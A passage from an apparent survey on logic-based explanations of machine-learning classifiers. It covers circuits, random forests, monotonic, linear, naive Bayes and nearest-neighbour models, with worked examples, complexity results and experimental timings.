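Researchers have extended these results to logical circuits. Here, a circuit combines features and negated features with AND and OR gates, and it outputs 1 for one class and 0 for the other. For a circuit, the sufficiency check has two steps:

1. *Conditioning* replaces the held features with their values, which takes linear time on any circuit.
2. A test determines whether the remaining circuit always gives the predicted class. If the class is 1, this is a *validity* test: does every input give 1? If the class is 0, it is a *consistency* test: does any input give 1?

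The second step is hard for circuits in general, because testing a circuit for consistency is the SAT problem. It is easy for *d-DNNF* circuits, in which the inputs of an AND gate share no features and the inputs of an OR gate are never true at the same time. These conditions make it possible to count the assignments of feature values for which the circuit outputs 1 without listing them. The counts multiply at an AND gate, because the choices are independent, and add up at an OR gate, because the cases don't overlap. Counts must cover the same features before they are added. The circuit is valid if the final count equals the number of possible assignments, and inconsistent if it is zero.

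The lender from earlier approves if x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) holds. The equivalent formula x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ (¬x₂ ∧ x₃)) is a d-DNNF, but the original is not, because x₂ and x₃ can both be true. To check whether a steady income guarantees approval, we set x₁ = 1 in the d-DNNF, which leaves x₂ ∨ (¬x₂ ∧ x₃). Of the four combinations of x₂ and x₃, two make x₂ true and one makes ¬x₂ ∧ x₃ true. That gives three approvals out of four, so income alone is not sufficient. If we added the counts for x₂ and x₃ in the original formula, we would get 2 + 2 = 4 and wrongly conclude that approval is certain, because we would count the combination where both are true twice.

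Two other well-known kinds of circuit have stricter rules and allow the same fast tests:

- An **OBDD** (ordered binary decision diagram) is a decision graph with Boolean features that tests them in the same order on every path, each at most once. Validity means that no path leads to 0, and consistency means that some path leads to 1.
- An **SDD** (sentential decision diagram) branches on whole formulas where an OBDD branches on single features. *On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers* (2022) describes its structure as OR nodes whose inputs are AND pairs. Every SDD is a d-DNNF, so counting works here too.

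Huang and colleagues stress that when several Boolean variables in a circuit represent one non-Boolean feature, an algorithm must treat them as a group, or its explanations may be wrong. For example, if three variables represent an applicant's age group, freeing just one of them makes no sense.

### Compiling a hard classifier into an easy one

d-DNNF circuits matter mainly because a program can translate, or *compile*, other classifiers into them. Few people train a d-DNNF directly as a classifier. Every check is fast once a classifier has been compiled, but the compilation can take exponential time and produce an exponentially large circuit.

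The decision diagrams that Shih and colleagues built from Bayesian network classifiers in 2018 are an example. Their method reads the features in a fixed order and merges two partly read inputs whenever the remaining features would lead to the same decisions for both. For the lender, every input with x₁ = 0 leads to refusal and every input with x₁ = x₂ = 1 leads to approval, so only inputs with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 require a test of x₃. The diagram therefore needs three nodes, while the full table has eight rows. If few inputs can share a node, the diagram can become almost as large as the table.

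Marques-Silva argued in 2022 that this exponential growth is common in practice and that compiling Bayesian networks still scaled poorly. Compilation can also be harder than computing the explanations directly. It is NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers, which later algorithms explain in polynomial time.

One method compiles a decision tree into the list of all its prime implicants, then uses the list to compare trees, explain predictions and handle missing data. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, prove that this list is exponentially long for some trees. They give polynomial-time algorithms for all three tasks, and these were orders of magnitude faster than the earlier method on the difficult trees.

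### Circuits for random forests

A random forest consists of many decision trees that vote on the class. Checking sufficiency is easy for each tree but hard for the whole forest. In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) compile forests into circuits in two stages.

The first stage builds a circuit that counts votes. For each tree, a small circuit outputs 1 if the tree votes for a given class. A *sorting network*, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of values in order, then sorts these outputs. Each comparison puts the larger of two values first. For values of 0 and 1, the larger is their OR and the smaller is their AND, so the network consists of OR and AND gates. After sorting, the k-th output is 1 exactly when at least k trees vote for the class. If three trees have outputs a, b and c, the second sorted output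 is ((a ∨ b) ∧ c) ∨ (a ∧ b), which is 1 exactly when at least two of them are 1.

With more than two classes, a class can win without a majority, so the method compares classes in pairs. To check that class A gets at least as many votes as class B among n trees, it sorts 2n true/false values, two per tree. One is true if the tree votes for A, and the other is true if the tree does not vote for B. At least n of these values are true exactly when A gets at least as many votes as B. The circuit for A uses an AND gate to combine the results of its comparisons with all the other classes.

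This stage is fast, taking at most 7.1 seconds for any of the 19 forests in the main comparison, which had 15 to 100 trees each. With 1,000 trees, the slowest took 324 seconds. But checking sufficiency on the resulting circuit must be hard, because the circuit has polynomial size and represents a classifier for which that check is hard.

The second stage builds the sorting network again, but represents every intermediate result as a decision graph. When it combines two graphs, it tracks which feature values are still possible on the current path and removes branches that no input can follow. Every path is then consistent, as the graph search requires. Ji and Darwiche give no useful bound on the time needed to combine graphs. The full compilation can't always take polynomial time unless P equals NP, because a polynomial-time compilation would allow the sufficiency check for forests to be done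 in polynomial time too.

The table shows some of their results. Sizes and times are averages for one class.

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Nodes after stage one | Nodes in the tractable version | Time for the tractable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mofn-3-7-10 | 10 | 100 | 2,062 | 22 | 0.5 s |
| iris | 4 | 100 | 8,851 | 119 | 3.9 s |
| shuttle | 9 | 50 | 9,987 | 29,637 | 126 s |
| waveform-21 | 21 | 9 | 551 | 341,053 | 156 s |
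| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 288 | 581,795 | 455 s |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 9,407 | 293,176 | 2,228 s |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 1,576 | 2,560,011 | 3,155 s |

The number of trees is a poor predictor of the final size. Nine trees over 21 features produced a graph thousands of times larger than 100 trees over four features did. For mofn-3-7-10, the tractable version is much smaller than the first circuit, presumably because the 100 trees had together learned a very simple rule.

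Ji and Darwiche describe their method as much more efficient than earlier ways of compiling forests, but the comparison covers only their method's first stage. On the ring dataset, with 25 trees, an earlier method took 151 seconds to build a decision diagram, a figure they copied from another paper. Their first stage took 0.02 seconds, but their tractable version took 512 seconds per class. All their forests were shallow, with a maximum depth of four. They acknowledge that methods based on SAT solvers can handle forests with more trees.

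In return, compilation gives very fast access to all the explanations of a decision. For ann-thyroid, compiling the three classes took nearly two hours in total, but listing every abductive explanation of a decision then took 0.03 seconds on average. Compilation is therefore worthwhile for a bank that has to explain thousands of decisions by the same classifier, but not for somebody who wants a single explanation. Listing can still be slow if a decision has many explanations. For ionosphere, the average decision had 761 abductive explanations, and listing them took 77 seconds.

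The compiled forests also made it possible to measure the smallest contrastive explanations, which had fewer than two features on average on every dataset. Changing one or two features was therefore usually enough to change a decision.

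## Monotonic, linear and naive Bayes classifiers

For a monotonic classifier, the sufficiency check only requires running the classifier on two inputs, so there is no need to read its structure as the algorithms for trees and circuits do. A classifier is *monotonic* if its classes have an order, such as grades from F to A, and raising one feature while the others stay the same never lowers the class. The lender from earlier is monotonic, since gaining an income, a property or a guarantor never turns an approval into a refusal. If increasing a feature never raises the class, as with debt, we can reverse the order of that feature's values.

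In *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021) describe monotonicity as desirable where fairness matters, because it rules out favouring a less qualified candidate. Researchers have even imposed it on neural networks.

### Comparing the lowest and highest completions

Suppose we hold some features at the instance's values and free the rest. The *lowest completion* gives every free feature its smallest value, and the *highest completion* gives each its largest. Any input that agrees with the instance on the held features lies between these two completions, so its class lies between theirs. If the two completions have the same class, every such input has that class, and the held features are sufficient. If the classes differ, at least one completion has a different class from the instance and is a counterexample.

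*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) builds this test into the deletion loop. Its example is a classifier that grades students on a quiz, an exam, homework and an optional research project, each marked from 0 to 10. The final score is the larger of the project mark and 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework. A score of at least 9 earns an A, 7 a B, 5 a C, 4 a D and 2 an E, and anything lower is an F. A student with the marks (10,10,5,0) scores 9.5 and gets an A.

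| Feature freed | Lowest completion | Highest completion | Grades | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (quiz) | (0,10,5,0) | (10,10,5,0) | C and A | keep 1 |
| 2 (exam) | (10,0,5,0) | (10,10,5,0) | E and A | keep 2 |
| 3 (homework) | (10,10,0,0) | (10,10,10,0) | A and A | drop 3 |
| 4 (project) | (10,10,0,0) | (10,10,10,10) | A and A | drop 4 |

The abductive explanation is {1,2}. Full marks on the quiz and the exam guarantee an A, whatever the student's marks in the other two. The highest completion always gets an A, because the student already has the top grade and better marks can't lower it. With only two classes, one of the two completions is always redundant, so each check needs only one run of the classifier.

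For a contrastive explanation, the loop starts with every feature free and tries to fix them one at a time. A feature can stay fixed as long as the two completions still have different grades.

| Feature fixed | Lowest completion | Highest completion | Grades | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (quiz) | (10,0,0,0) | (10,10,10,10) | E and A | leave 1 fixed |
| 2 (exam) | (10,10,0,0) | (10,10,10,10) | A and A | free 2 again |
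| 3 (homework) | (10,0,5,0) | (10,10,5,10) | E and A | leave 3 fixed |
| 4 (project) | (10,0,5,0) | (10,10,5,0) | E and A | leave 4 fixed |

The result is {2}, so changing the exam mark alone can change the grade. If the loop tries the exam before the quiz, it returns {1} instead. The counterexample it finds for the exam uses a mark of 0, although a mark of 9 would be enough to lower the score to 8.9 and the grade to a B.

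Both loops run the classifier at most twice per feature. They need no encoding or solver, and they work the same way whether the classifier is a formula, a neural network or a collection of trees. For monotonic Bayesian networks, they also make compilation unnecessary.

### The slack rule for linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes a score w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b and predicts the positive class if the score is above 0. Each feature adds to the score independently, so we can work out the worst case for each free feature separately. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) turned this into a simple rule in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*.

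Suppose the instance v has the positive class. Its *margin* Γ is its score. The *loss* δᵢ of feature i is the most that the score can fall if only that feature changes:

δᵢ = (contribution of feature i at vᵢ) − (lowest contribution of feature i over its domain)

For a numerical feature between λᵢ and μᵢ, this is wᵢ(vᵢ − λᵢ) if the weight is positive and wᵢ(vᵢ − μᵢ) if it is negative. If we free a set of features Y, the lowest possible score is Γ minus the losses of the features in Y. The held features are therefore sufficient exactly when

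Σ δᵢ (over i in Y) < Γ

For an instance of the negative class, the same reasoning applies to how far the score can rise, except that the total rise may equal the distance to 0, because a score of exactly 0 is still classified as negative.

For example, with three binary features and the score 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 2.5, the instance (1,1,1) has a margin of 3.5 and losses of 3, 2 and 1.

| Free features | Total loss | Lowest score | Positive class guaranteed? |
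|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | yes |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2, 3 | 3 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1, 3 | 4 | −0.5 | no |
| 1, 2 | 5 | −1.5 | no |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | −2.5 | no |

We can free {2,3} or {1}, but nothing more in either case, so the abductive explanations are {1} and {2,3}. The contrastive explanations are {1,2} and {1,3}.

To find a *smallest* abductive explanation, we free the features in order of increasing loss until freeing the next one would use up the margin. Here we free feature 3, then feature 2, for a total loss of 3. Freeing feature 1 as well would bring the total to 6, so we keep it fixed, and the explanation is {1}.

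This procedure always gives a smallest explanation. No set of j features has a lower total loss than the j features with the smallest losses, so if any j features can be free together, those j can be too. The procedure therefore frees as many features as possible, which leaves the fewest fixed. By the same argument, freeing the features with the *largest* losses first, until the total reaches the margin, gives a smallest contrastive explanation.

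Marques-Silva and colleagues point out that the problem resembles the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Knapsack items differ in value as well as weight, but here every feature adds the same amount to the explanation's size, so sorting is enough and the whole computation takes O(m log m) time for m features. Monotonicity alone doesn't make smallest explanations easy to find, since finding one is hard even for monotonic neural networks, as a later section explains.

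The deletion loop could also call a solver for each check. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) describes this for linear support vector classifiers, with one linear program per feature. This also takes polynomial time, but the slack rule needs only an addition and a comparison per check.

The rule can also make an explanation of numerical features more general. If income has a positive weight, a higher income can only support a positive prediction, so the explanation can require an income of at least 30,000 instead of exactly 30,000.

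The weights of a linear classifier don't by themselves explain a decision, although many people regard linear classifiers as interpretable. If a feature is already at its worst value, its loss is zero and no explanation of the decision contains it, even if its weight is very large.

### Naive Bayes as a linear classifier

For each class c, a naive Bayes classifier multiplies the probability of the class, Pr(c), by the probability of each feature value given that class, Pr(xᵢ | c). It predicts the class with the largest product. It is called "naive" because it treats the features as independent once the class is known.

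Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. With two classes, ⊕ and ⊖, the classifier predicts ⊕ if

log [Pr(⊕) / Pr(⊖)] + Σ log [Pr(xᵢ | ⊕) / Pr(xᵢ | ⊖)] > 0

The first term is a constant, and each feature contributes one term that depends only on its own value, so the slack rule applies directly. A feature with several categories has one possible contribution per category. The same is true of generalised additive models, which the next section covers. The logarithm of a zero probability is undefined, so Marques-Silva and colleagues use a sufficiently large negative number instead.

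Their example predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from which of four stations they like. Only 10% of listeners are young. The listener being classified likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes 2 and 4. The contributions below use natural logarithms, and positive numbers favour "young".

| Feature | Pr given young | Pr given old | Contribution | Contribution of the opposite answer | Loss |
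|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| likes station 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 3.46 | −2.97 | 6.42 |
| dislikes station 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 | −2.94 | 5.89 |
| likes station 3 | 0.02 | 0.34 | −2.83 | 0.40 | 0 |
| dislikes station 4 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.16 | −1.32 | 2.48 |

The constant is log(0.10/0.90) = −2.20, which brings the margin to 2.53, and the prediction is "young". Freeing features 3 and 4 together lowers the margin by at most 2.48, so the prediction can't change. Freeing either feature 1 or feature 2 alone can change it. The only abductive explanation is therefore {1,2}, which means liking station 1 and disliking station 2.

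We can confirm this with the original probabilities. In the worst case, the listener likes both station 3 and station 4. The product is then 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.000361 for "young" and 0.90 × 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.34 × 0.75 = 0.000344 for "old". The gap is so narrow that rounding the margin and the loss to one decimal place would make both 2.5, and the program would wrongly rule out freeing both features.

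### When there is more than one margin

The slack rule compares two classes. With more classes, the predicted class must outscore every other class, and each comparison has its own margin and losses. We can check sufficiency against the other classes one at a time, so the deletion loop still finds a minimal explanation in polynomial time. But the features with the smallest losses in one comparison may have large losses in another, so sorting features by loss no longer guarantees a smallest explanation.

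The same difficulty arises with only two classes if the classifier may abstain. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) studies linear models that reject an input, for example by passing it to a human expert, when its score lies between two thresholds. If the model accepts an instance, the method from 2020 still works, with the margin measured from the relevant threshold. If the model rejects it, the held features must keep the score strictly between the thresholds, so each feature has two losses, one for each direction in which the score can move.

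Suppose the score is allowed to rise or fall by less than 2. Feature a can lower it by 1.5 but not raise it, feature b can raise it by 1.5 but not lower it, and feature c can move it by 1 either way. The best choice is to free a and b together and hold only c fixed. Freeing c first because it looks safest would mean that neither a nor b could be freed.

Fernandes and Rocha therefore use integer programming for rejected instances. Their formulation is NP-hard, but in experiments on ten public datasets it was consistently faster than an earlier method that solved linear programs and didn't guarantee a smallest explanation.

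### Listing all the explanations

For linear classifiers, an algorithm can also list every abductive explanation of a decision with *polynomial delay*, which means that the wait for each next explanation is at most polynomial in the size of the input. No algorithm can list them all in polynomial time, because there can be exponentially many. For example, if 20 features have equal losses and any 10 of them are sufficient but no 9 are, there are 184,756 explanations.

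The algorithm by Marques-Silva and colleagues goes through the features in order of decreasing loss and decides whether to hold each one. The held losses must add up to more than the total loss minus the margin, which is 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 in the linear example. The search has two rules:

- When the held losses exceed this threshold, it reports the held features and stops extending that set.
- It never enters a branch in which holding all the remaining features would still not be enough.

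In the example, holding feature 1 gives 3, which reaches the threshold, so the search reports {1}. It then leaves feature 1 free. Features 2 and 3 together also give 3, so it holds both and reports {2,3}. If either of them were free as well, the total could not reach the threshold, so the search ends.

Every reported set is minimal because the last feature added has the smallest loss in the set, and the total was too low without it. Removing any other feature would lower the total at least as much. The second rule removes all dead ends, so every branch the search enters leads to an explanation. After the initial sorting, the search therefore takes at most a linear number of steps to get from one explanation to the next.

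Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, add a fifth station to the radio example, with the same probabilities as station 1. For a listener who likes only stations 1 and 5, the losses of features 1 to 5 are 6.43, 5.90, 3.23, 2.49 and 6.43, and the threshold is 15.23. The search finds five explanations:

| Explanation | Sum of held losses |
|---|---|
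| {1, 2, 5} | 18.76 |
| {1, 3, 5} | 16.09 |
| {1, 4, 5} | 15.35 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 15.56 |
| {2, 3, 5} | 15.56 |

Marques-Silva notes in the 2022 survey that a similar search lists the contrastive explanations.

Explanations of monotonic classifiers probably can't be enumerated with polynomial delay. Marques-Silva and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for a monotonic classifier with m features, deciding whether a decision has more than m/2 abductive explanations is NP-complete, and that the same holds for contrastive explanations. Their proof turns a SAT formula with k variables into a monotonic classifier with 2k features. Each variable gets a pair of features, one for the variable being true and one for it being false. If every feature is 1, each of the k pairs is an abductive explanation. Another explanation exists only if some choice of one feature from each pair satisfies the formula.

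They therefore list explanations with a SAT solver, which generates sets of features to free. If the held features are sufficient, the loop reduces them to an abductive explanation. If not, it reduces the free features to a contrastive one. Either way, the algorithm adds a clause that prevents it from finding the same explanation again. For the student with the A, the solver's first set might contain only the homework mark. This yields the abductive explanation {1,2}, and the new clause requires the quiz or the exam to be free. The next two sets yield the contrastive explanations {1} and {2}, whose clauses require both marks to be held. The three clauses contradict each other, so the fourth solver call finds no new set and the list is complete.

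### Running times in 2020 and 2021

The 2020 experiments covered naive Bayes classifiers for 37 datasets and 94,174 instances. The program listed up to a million abductive explanations per instance, which took 0.23 seconds on average and never more than 12. A single explanation took at most a few tens of microseconds. The explainer Anchor, which estimates a sufficient set of features by sampling, took an average of 1.55 seconds per instance, and SHAP took an average of 99.58 seconds.

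Marques-Silva and colleagues also compared their program with the compiler of Shih and colleagues. With limits of two hours and 32 GB of memory, the compiler processed only 9 of the 37 classifiers, taking between 1 and 4,300 seconds for each. Even excluding compilation time, listing the explanations from the compiled circuits was 4 to 20 times slower than with the new algorithm. Because the compiler accepted only binary features, Marques-Silva and colleagues had to convert the categorical features and retrain the classifiers for this comparison, which they acknowledge wasn't ideal.

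For monotonic classifiers, the time depends almost entirely on the classifier itself. In the 2021 experiments, one classifier was a neural network with COMET, a tool that makes its predictions monotonic. Explaining an instance took an average of 105.92 seconds, and the classifier accounted for all but 0.02 seconds of this. Two smaller tests compared the method with Anchor:

| Dataset | Classifier runs per explanation, formal method | Classifier runs, Anchor | Time per explanation, formal method | Time, Anchor | Anchor explanations that were wrong |
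|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankruptcyRisk | 24 | 1,217 | 0.009 s | 0.11 s | 64.1% |
| PimaMono | 16 | 2,967 | 1.8 s | 11.2 s | 18.8% |

An explanation counted as wrong if some input matched it but had a different class. The formal explanations were no longer than Anchor's on BankruptcyRisk and almost exactly as long on PimaMono, so the guarantee of correctness added almost no length in these cases. The tests were small, with 39 and 69 instances, partly because few monotonic classifiers were publicly available. PimaMono is a subset of a larger dataset, chosen to be monotonic.

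### What the methods assume

Both methods need the smallest and largest possible values of each numerical feature. Without an upper limit on income, for example, there is no highest completion. Limits that are too wide can add unnecessary features to an explanation, because they can increase a feature's loss. If age has a weight of 0.02 per year, a 48-year-old applicant's age has a loss of 0.6 when the minimum age is 18, but 0.96 when it is 0. If the limits are too narrow, the guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside them.

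The two-completion method also needs a classifier that is monotonic. Suppose a classifier labels body temperatures as normal or abnormal, and a patient has a temperature of 41 °C. The lowest and highest possible temperatures are both abnormal, so the method would conclude that the patient's temperature doesn't matter, although 37 °C would be normal. The method can't detect this error because it checks only the two extremes. The classifier's construction or a separate proof must therefore guarantee monotonicity. Monotonicity in only some features isn't enough, and Marques-Silva and colleagues left that case to future research.

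Both methods assume that the free features can vary independently. Cooper and Marques-Silva give the example of a medicine that doctors may prescribe to anyone with flu who isn't pregnant. Bob, who has flu, gets the medicine. If every combination of features is allowed, the only explanation is that Bob has flu and isn't pregnant. That he is a man with flu becomes a second explanation if we exclude pregnant men. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* warns that ignoring such constraints can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations.

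The two-completion method can handle some constraints. To explain a positive decision, it only needs the lowest completion, so there must be a single lowest input among those the constraints allow. Cooper and Marques-Silva show that this works over finite domains if the constraints are *min-closed*, meaning that for any two allowed inputs, taking the smaller value of each feature gives another allowed input. Negative decisions require the same property with the larger values. Both properties hold for the rule that nobody has worked for more years than they have lived. They fail for the rule that exactly one of three boxes must be ticked, because if two forms have different boxes ticked, taking the smaller values leaves no box ticked and taking the larger values leaves two. For a linear classifier, we can avoid this problem by treating the three boxes as one feature with three values.

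## What makes the check easy or hard

Holding some features at the instance's values leaves a smaller classifier over the free features. The held features are sufficient exactly when this smaller classifier is constant, meaning that it gives every input the same class. The algorithms for trees, circuits, monotonic classifiers and linear classifiers all test for this. Explanations can therefore be found quickly for a family of classifiers if an algorithm can quickly test whether its members are constant. Cooper and Marques-Silva also proved the converse, so no method can find explanations quickly for a family in which this test is hard.

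### Testing whether a classifier is constant

The theorem applies to any family of binary classifiers in which fixing some of a classifier's features gives another classifier in the family. Linear classifiers are such a family, because fixing a feature only changes the constant term. For any such family, finding an abductive explanation of a positive decision takes polynomial time if and only if deciding whether a classifier is always positive takes polynomial time.

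The deletion loop proves one direction. For the other, suppose we have a fast program for explaining positive decisions and want to know whether some classifier is always positive. We run the classifier on any input. If the class is negative, the answer is no. Otherwise, we use the program to explain the decision. The empty set is sufficient exactly when the class never changes, and it is then the only minimal explanation, so the classifier is always positive exactly when the program returns the empty set.

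The same theorem holds for negative decisions, with "always negative" in place of "always positive". One of the two tests can be easy while the other is hard. A formula in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF) is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of features and negated features. The lender's rule in this form is (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃). The held features guarantee a refusal if they contradict every term, which we can check in one pass through the formula. They guarantee an approval if the remaining terms cover every combination of the free features, which is harder to check because deciding whether a DNF is always true is coNP-complete.

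A *decision set* has if-then rules for one class and a default class for inputs that match no rule, so it is a DNF in another notation. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets than for decision trees, even though the rules look simple. In a *decision list*, the first matching rule determines the class. Such a list can express a DNF for either class, so both tests are hard.

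### Scores and thresholds

Many classifiers compute a score f(x) and predict the positive class if the score exceeds a threshold t. The held features guarantee a positive decision if the minimum of f over the free features is above t, and a negative decision if the maximum is at most t. The difficulty of the check therefore depends on how hard it is to minimise or maximise f.

Some scores are easy to minimise but can be hard to maximise. A function is *submodular* if f(min(x,y)) + f(max(x,y)) ≤ f(x) + f(y) for all inputs x and y, where min and max apply to each feature separately. This expresses diminishing returns. Cooper and Marques-Silva give the example of a bank that scores couples who apply for a loan. The score includes the higher salary, a fraction of the lower one, a bonus if at least one partner is above a minimum age, and another bonus if at least one is below a maximum age. A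 higher age can raise or lower this score, so the classifier is not monotonic. But the score is submodular, and polynomial-time algorithms can minimise submodular functions over finite domains, so approvals are easy to explain. Maximising submodular functions is NP-hard in general, so the same method does not work for refusals.

For example, suppose each node of a graph is a Boolean feature, and the score is the number of edges whose two ends have different values. If we hold some nodes at 0 and others at 1, the lowest possible score is the smallest number of edges whose removal separates the two groups. Finding it is the minimum cut problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. Finding the highest possible score is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

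A classifier may also require each of several scores to pass its own threshold. We can guarantee an approval by checking the scores one at a time, but to guarantee a refusal we must show that no input passes all the thresholds together, even if each is easy to pass alone. When the scores are linear, a linear program can decide this for real-valued features, but Boolean features make it an integer programming problem, which is hard in general.

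### Why a majority vote over easy trees is hard

*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) proved that deciding whether a set of features is an abductive explanation of a random forest's decision is D^P-complete.

To prove hardness, they start from a problem already known to be D^P-complete, which is deciding whether a set of feature values is a prime implicant of a DNF. They turn a DNF with n terms into a random forest:

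1. For each term, they build a tree that tests the term's features one after another. An input that passes every test reaches a leaf with class 1. An input that fails any test goes straight to a leaf with class 0.
2. They add n − 1 trees that consist of a single leaf with class 1.

The forest has 2n − 1 trees, so a class needs n votes to win. The n − 1 constant trees always vote for class 1, so it needs only one more vote. The forest therefore predicts class 1 exactly when at least one term of the DNF is true. Since the forest and the DNF compute the same function, the abductive explanations of class 1 are prime implicants of the DNF. A fast algorithm for recognising the explanations would also recognise the prime implicants.

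The lender's DNF has two terms, so its forest has three trees:

| Applicant | Tree for x₁ ∧ x₂ | Tree for x₁ ∧ x₃ | Constant tree | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| (1,1,0) | approve | refuse | approve | approve |
| (1,0,0) | refuse | refuse | approve | refuse |
| (0,1,1) | refuse | refuse | approve | refuse |

Each of these trees is simple, with at most one path to class 1. The vote makes the check hard because a counterexample must make a majority of the trees vote for another class, and the paths it would have to follow in different trees may contradict each other.

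The sufficiency check alone is coNP-complete for forests. A forest can encode a DNF, and when no features are fixed, the check amounts to deciding whether that DNF is always true. Unlike with a DNF, the check is hard for both classes, because swapping the classes on all the leaves gives a forest of the same size that makes the opposite decisions.

### Few trees or shallow trees

A hard problem may become manageable if some part of the input is small. *Parameterised complexity* measures running time in terms of both the input size n and a second number k, such as the number of trees. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where f may grow very fast but c is a constant that does not depend on k. A running time of n^k is much worse. When n = 1,000 and k = 10, n^k is 10³⁰, while 2^k · n is about a million.

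Limiting the depth of the trees hardly helps. If every tree has depth one, each vote depends on a single feature, so the slack rule for linear classifiers works when there are two classes. At depth two, the problem is hard. This follows from the hardness of MAX-2-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies at least a given number of two-variable clauses. A tree of depth two can represent each clause, and trees with constant output can shift the majority threshold to the required number.

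Limiting the number of trees helps more. Every input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, so with t trees of at most s leaves each, we can go through all of the at most sᵗ combinations of leaves. For each combination, we check whether the paths are compatible with each other and with the held features, and count the votes. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, but 100 such trees give 10²⁰⁰. This method takes polynomial time for any fixed number of trees, but the exponent grows with that number. If we treat both t and s as parameters, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, because sᵗ depends only on the parameters.

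Ordyniak and colleagues developed a more general method that translates a classifier into a Boolean circuit and expresses the definition of an explanation in monadic second-order logic, whose formulas can refer to sets of elements as well as single ones. If the circuit's graph is close enough to a tree, an algorithm can evaluate the formula in fixed-parameter time. To include forests, they had to add majority gates to the circuits and counting to the logic. Many of their hardness proofs start from the problem of deciding whether a model gives every input the same class, which is the test in Cooper and Marques-Silva's theorem.

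### Nearest neighbours

A *k-nearest-neighbour* classifier stores its training data and gives each new input the majority class among the k closest training points. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) studied such classifiers with two classes and an odd k. They found that the difficulty of the sufficiency check depends on both k and the distance measure.

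**Euclidean distance.** An input x is at least as close to a training point a as to another training point c if ‖x − a‖² ≤ ‖x − c‖². Expanding both sides gives the term x·x on each, which cancels and leaves

2(a − c)·x ≥ a·a − c·c

For k = 1, we look for a counterexample by choosing a training point a from the other class and requiring x to be at least as close to a as to every point of the predicted class. Each of these requirements is a linear inequality in x, so together with the constraints that fix the held features, they form a linear program. If no choice of a gives a program with a solution, the held features are sufficient. Ties may require some of the inequalities to be strict, which linear programming can also handle.

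For larger k, we solve one linear program for each choice of (k + 1)/2 points of the other class, which will form the majority, and (k − 1)/2 points of the predicted class, which may be just as close or closer. The number of programs is polynomial for any fixed k but grows quickly with k. With 500 training points in each class, it is about 62 million for k = 3 and 2.6 trillion for k = 5. For the related problem of finding an input of the other class within a given distance, Barceló and colleagues proved that the exponent probably has to grow with k.

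**Other distances with k = 1.** The ℓ₁ distance adds up the absolute differences between the features, and the Hamming distance counts the binary features that differ. Neither has squared terms to cancel, but a simpler argument works for k = 1. Suppose a counterexample z is closest to a training point a of the other class. Changing all the free features of z to a's values reduces the distance to a by the full size of the change, and the distance to any other point by at most that much. The closest point is therefore still a, so the new input is also a counterexample.

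This means we need to test only one input for each training point of the other class. The input takes its held features from the instance and its free features from the training point. Suppose the training data consist of an approved applicant (1,1,1) and a refused applicant (0,0,0), and we want to explain the approval of (1,1,1). If we hold only feature 1, the input to test is (1,0,0), which is closer to the refused applicant, so {1} is not sufficient. If we hold features 1 and 2, the input is (1,1,0), which is closer to the approved applicant, so {1,2} is sufficient.

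**Other distances with k ≥ 3.** A counterexample now needs several neighbours of the other class, and moving closer to one of them may mean moving away from another. Barceló and colleagues proved that the check is coNP-complete for every fixed odd k of at least 3, under both distances. For ℓ₁, they use the partition problem, which asks whether a list of positive whole numbers v₁, …, vₙ can be split into two groups with the same sum. For k = 3, the training data are:

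- (0, …, 0), with class 1
- (2v₁, …, 2vₙ), with class 1
- (v₁, …, vₙ), twice, with class 0

An input gets class 1 only if both outer points are at least as close to it as the middle point, since ties go to class 1. The best value for feature i is either 0 or 2vᵢ. At 0, the feature makes the first outer point closer than the middle point by vᵢ and the second outer point farther by vᵢ. At 2vᵢ, it does the opposite. Both outer points are close enough only if these effects balance, so the numbers vᵢ for the features set to 0 must have the same sum as the rest.

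For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the input (0,0,6) is at distance 6 from every training point and gets class 1. For 1, 2 and 4, no equal split exists, so every input gets class 0. Testing whether this classifier is constant therefore solves the partition problem. The full proof adds a few held features so that no training point appears twice.

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier with Euclidean distance also decides by vote, but the check takes polynomial time when k is fixed. There are then only polynomially many possible majorities, and each gives a region with flat sides that a linear program can search. This argument does not carry over to random forests, because the number of voting trees is part of the input, or to ℓ₁ distance, because the regions no longer have a shape that linear programming can handle.

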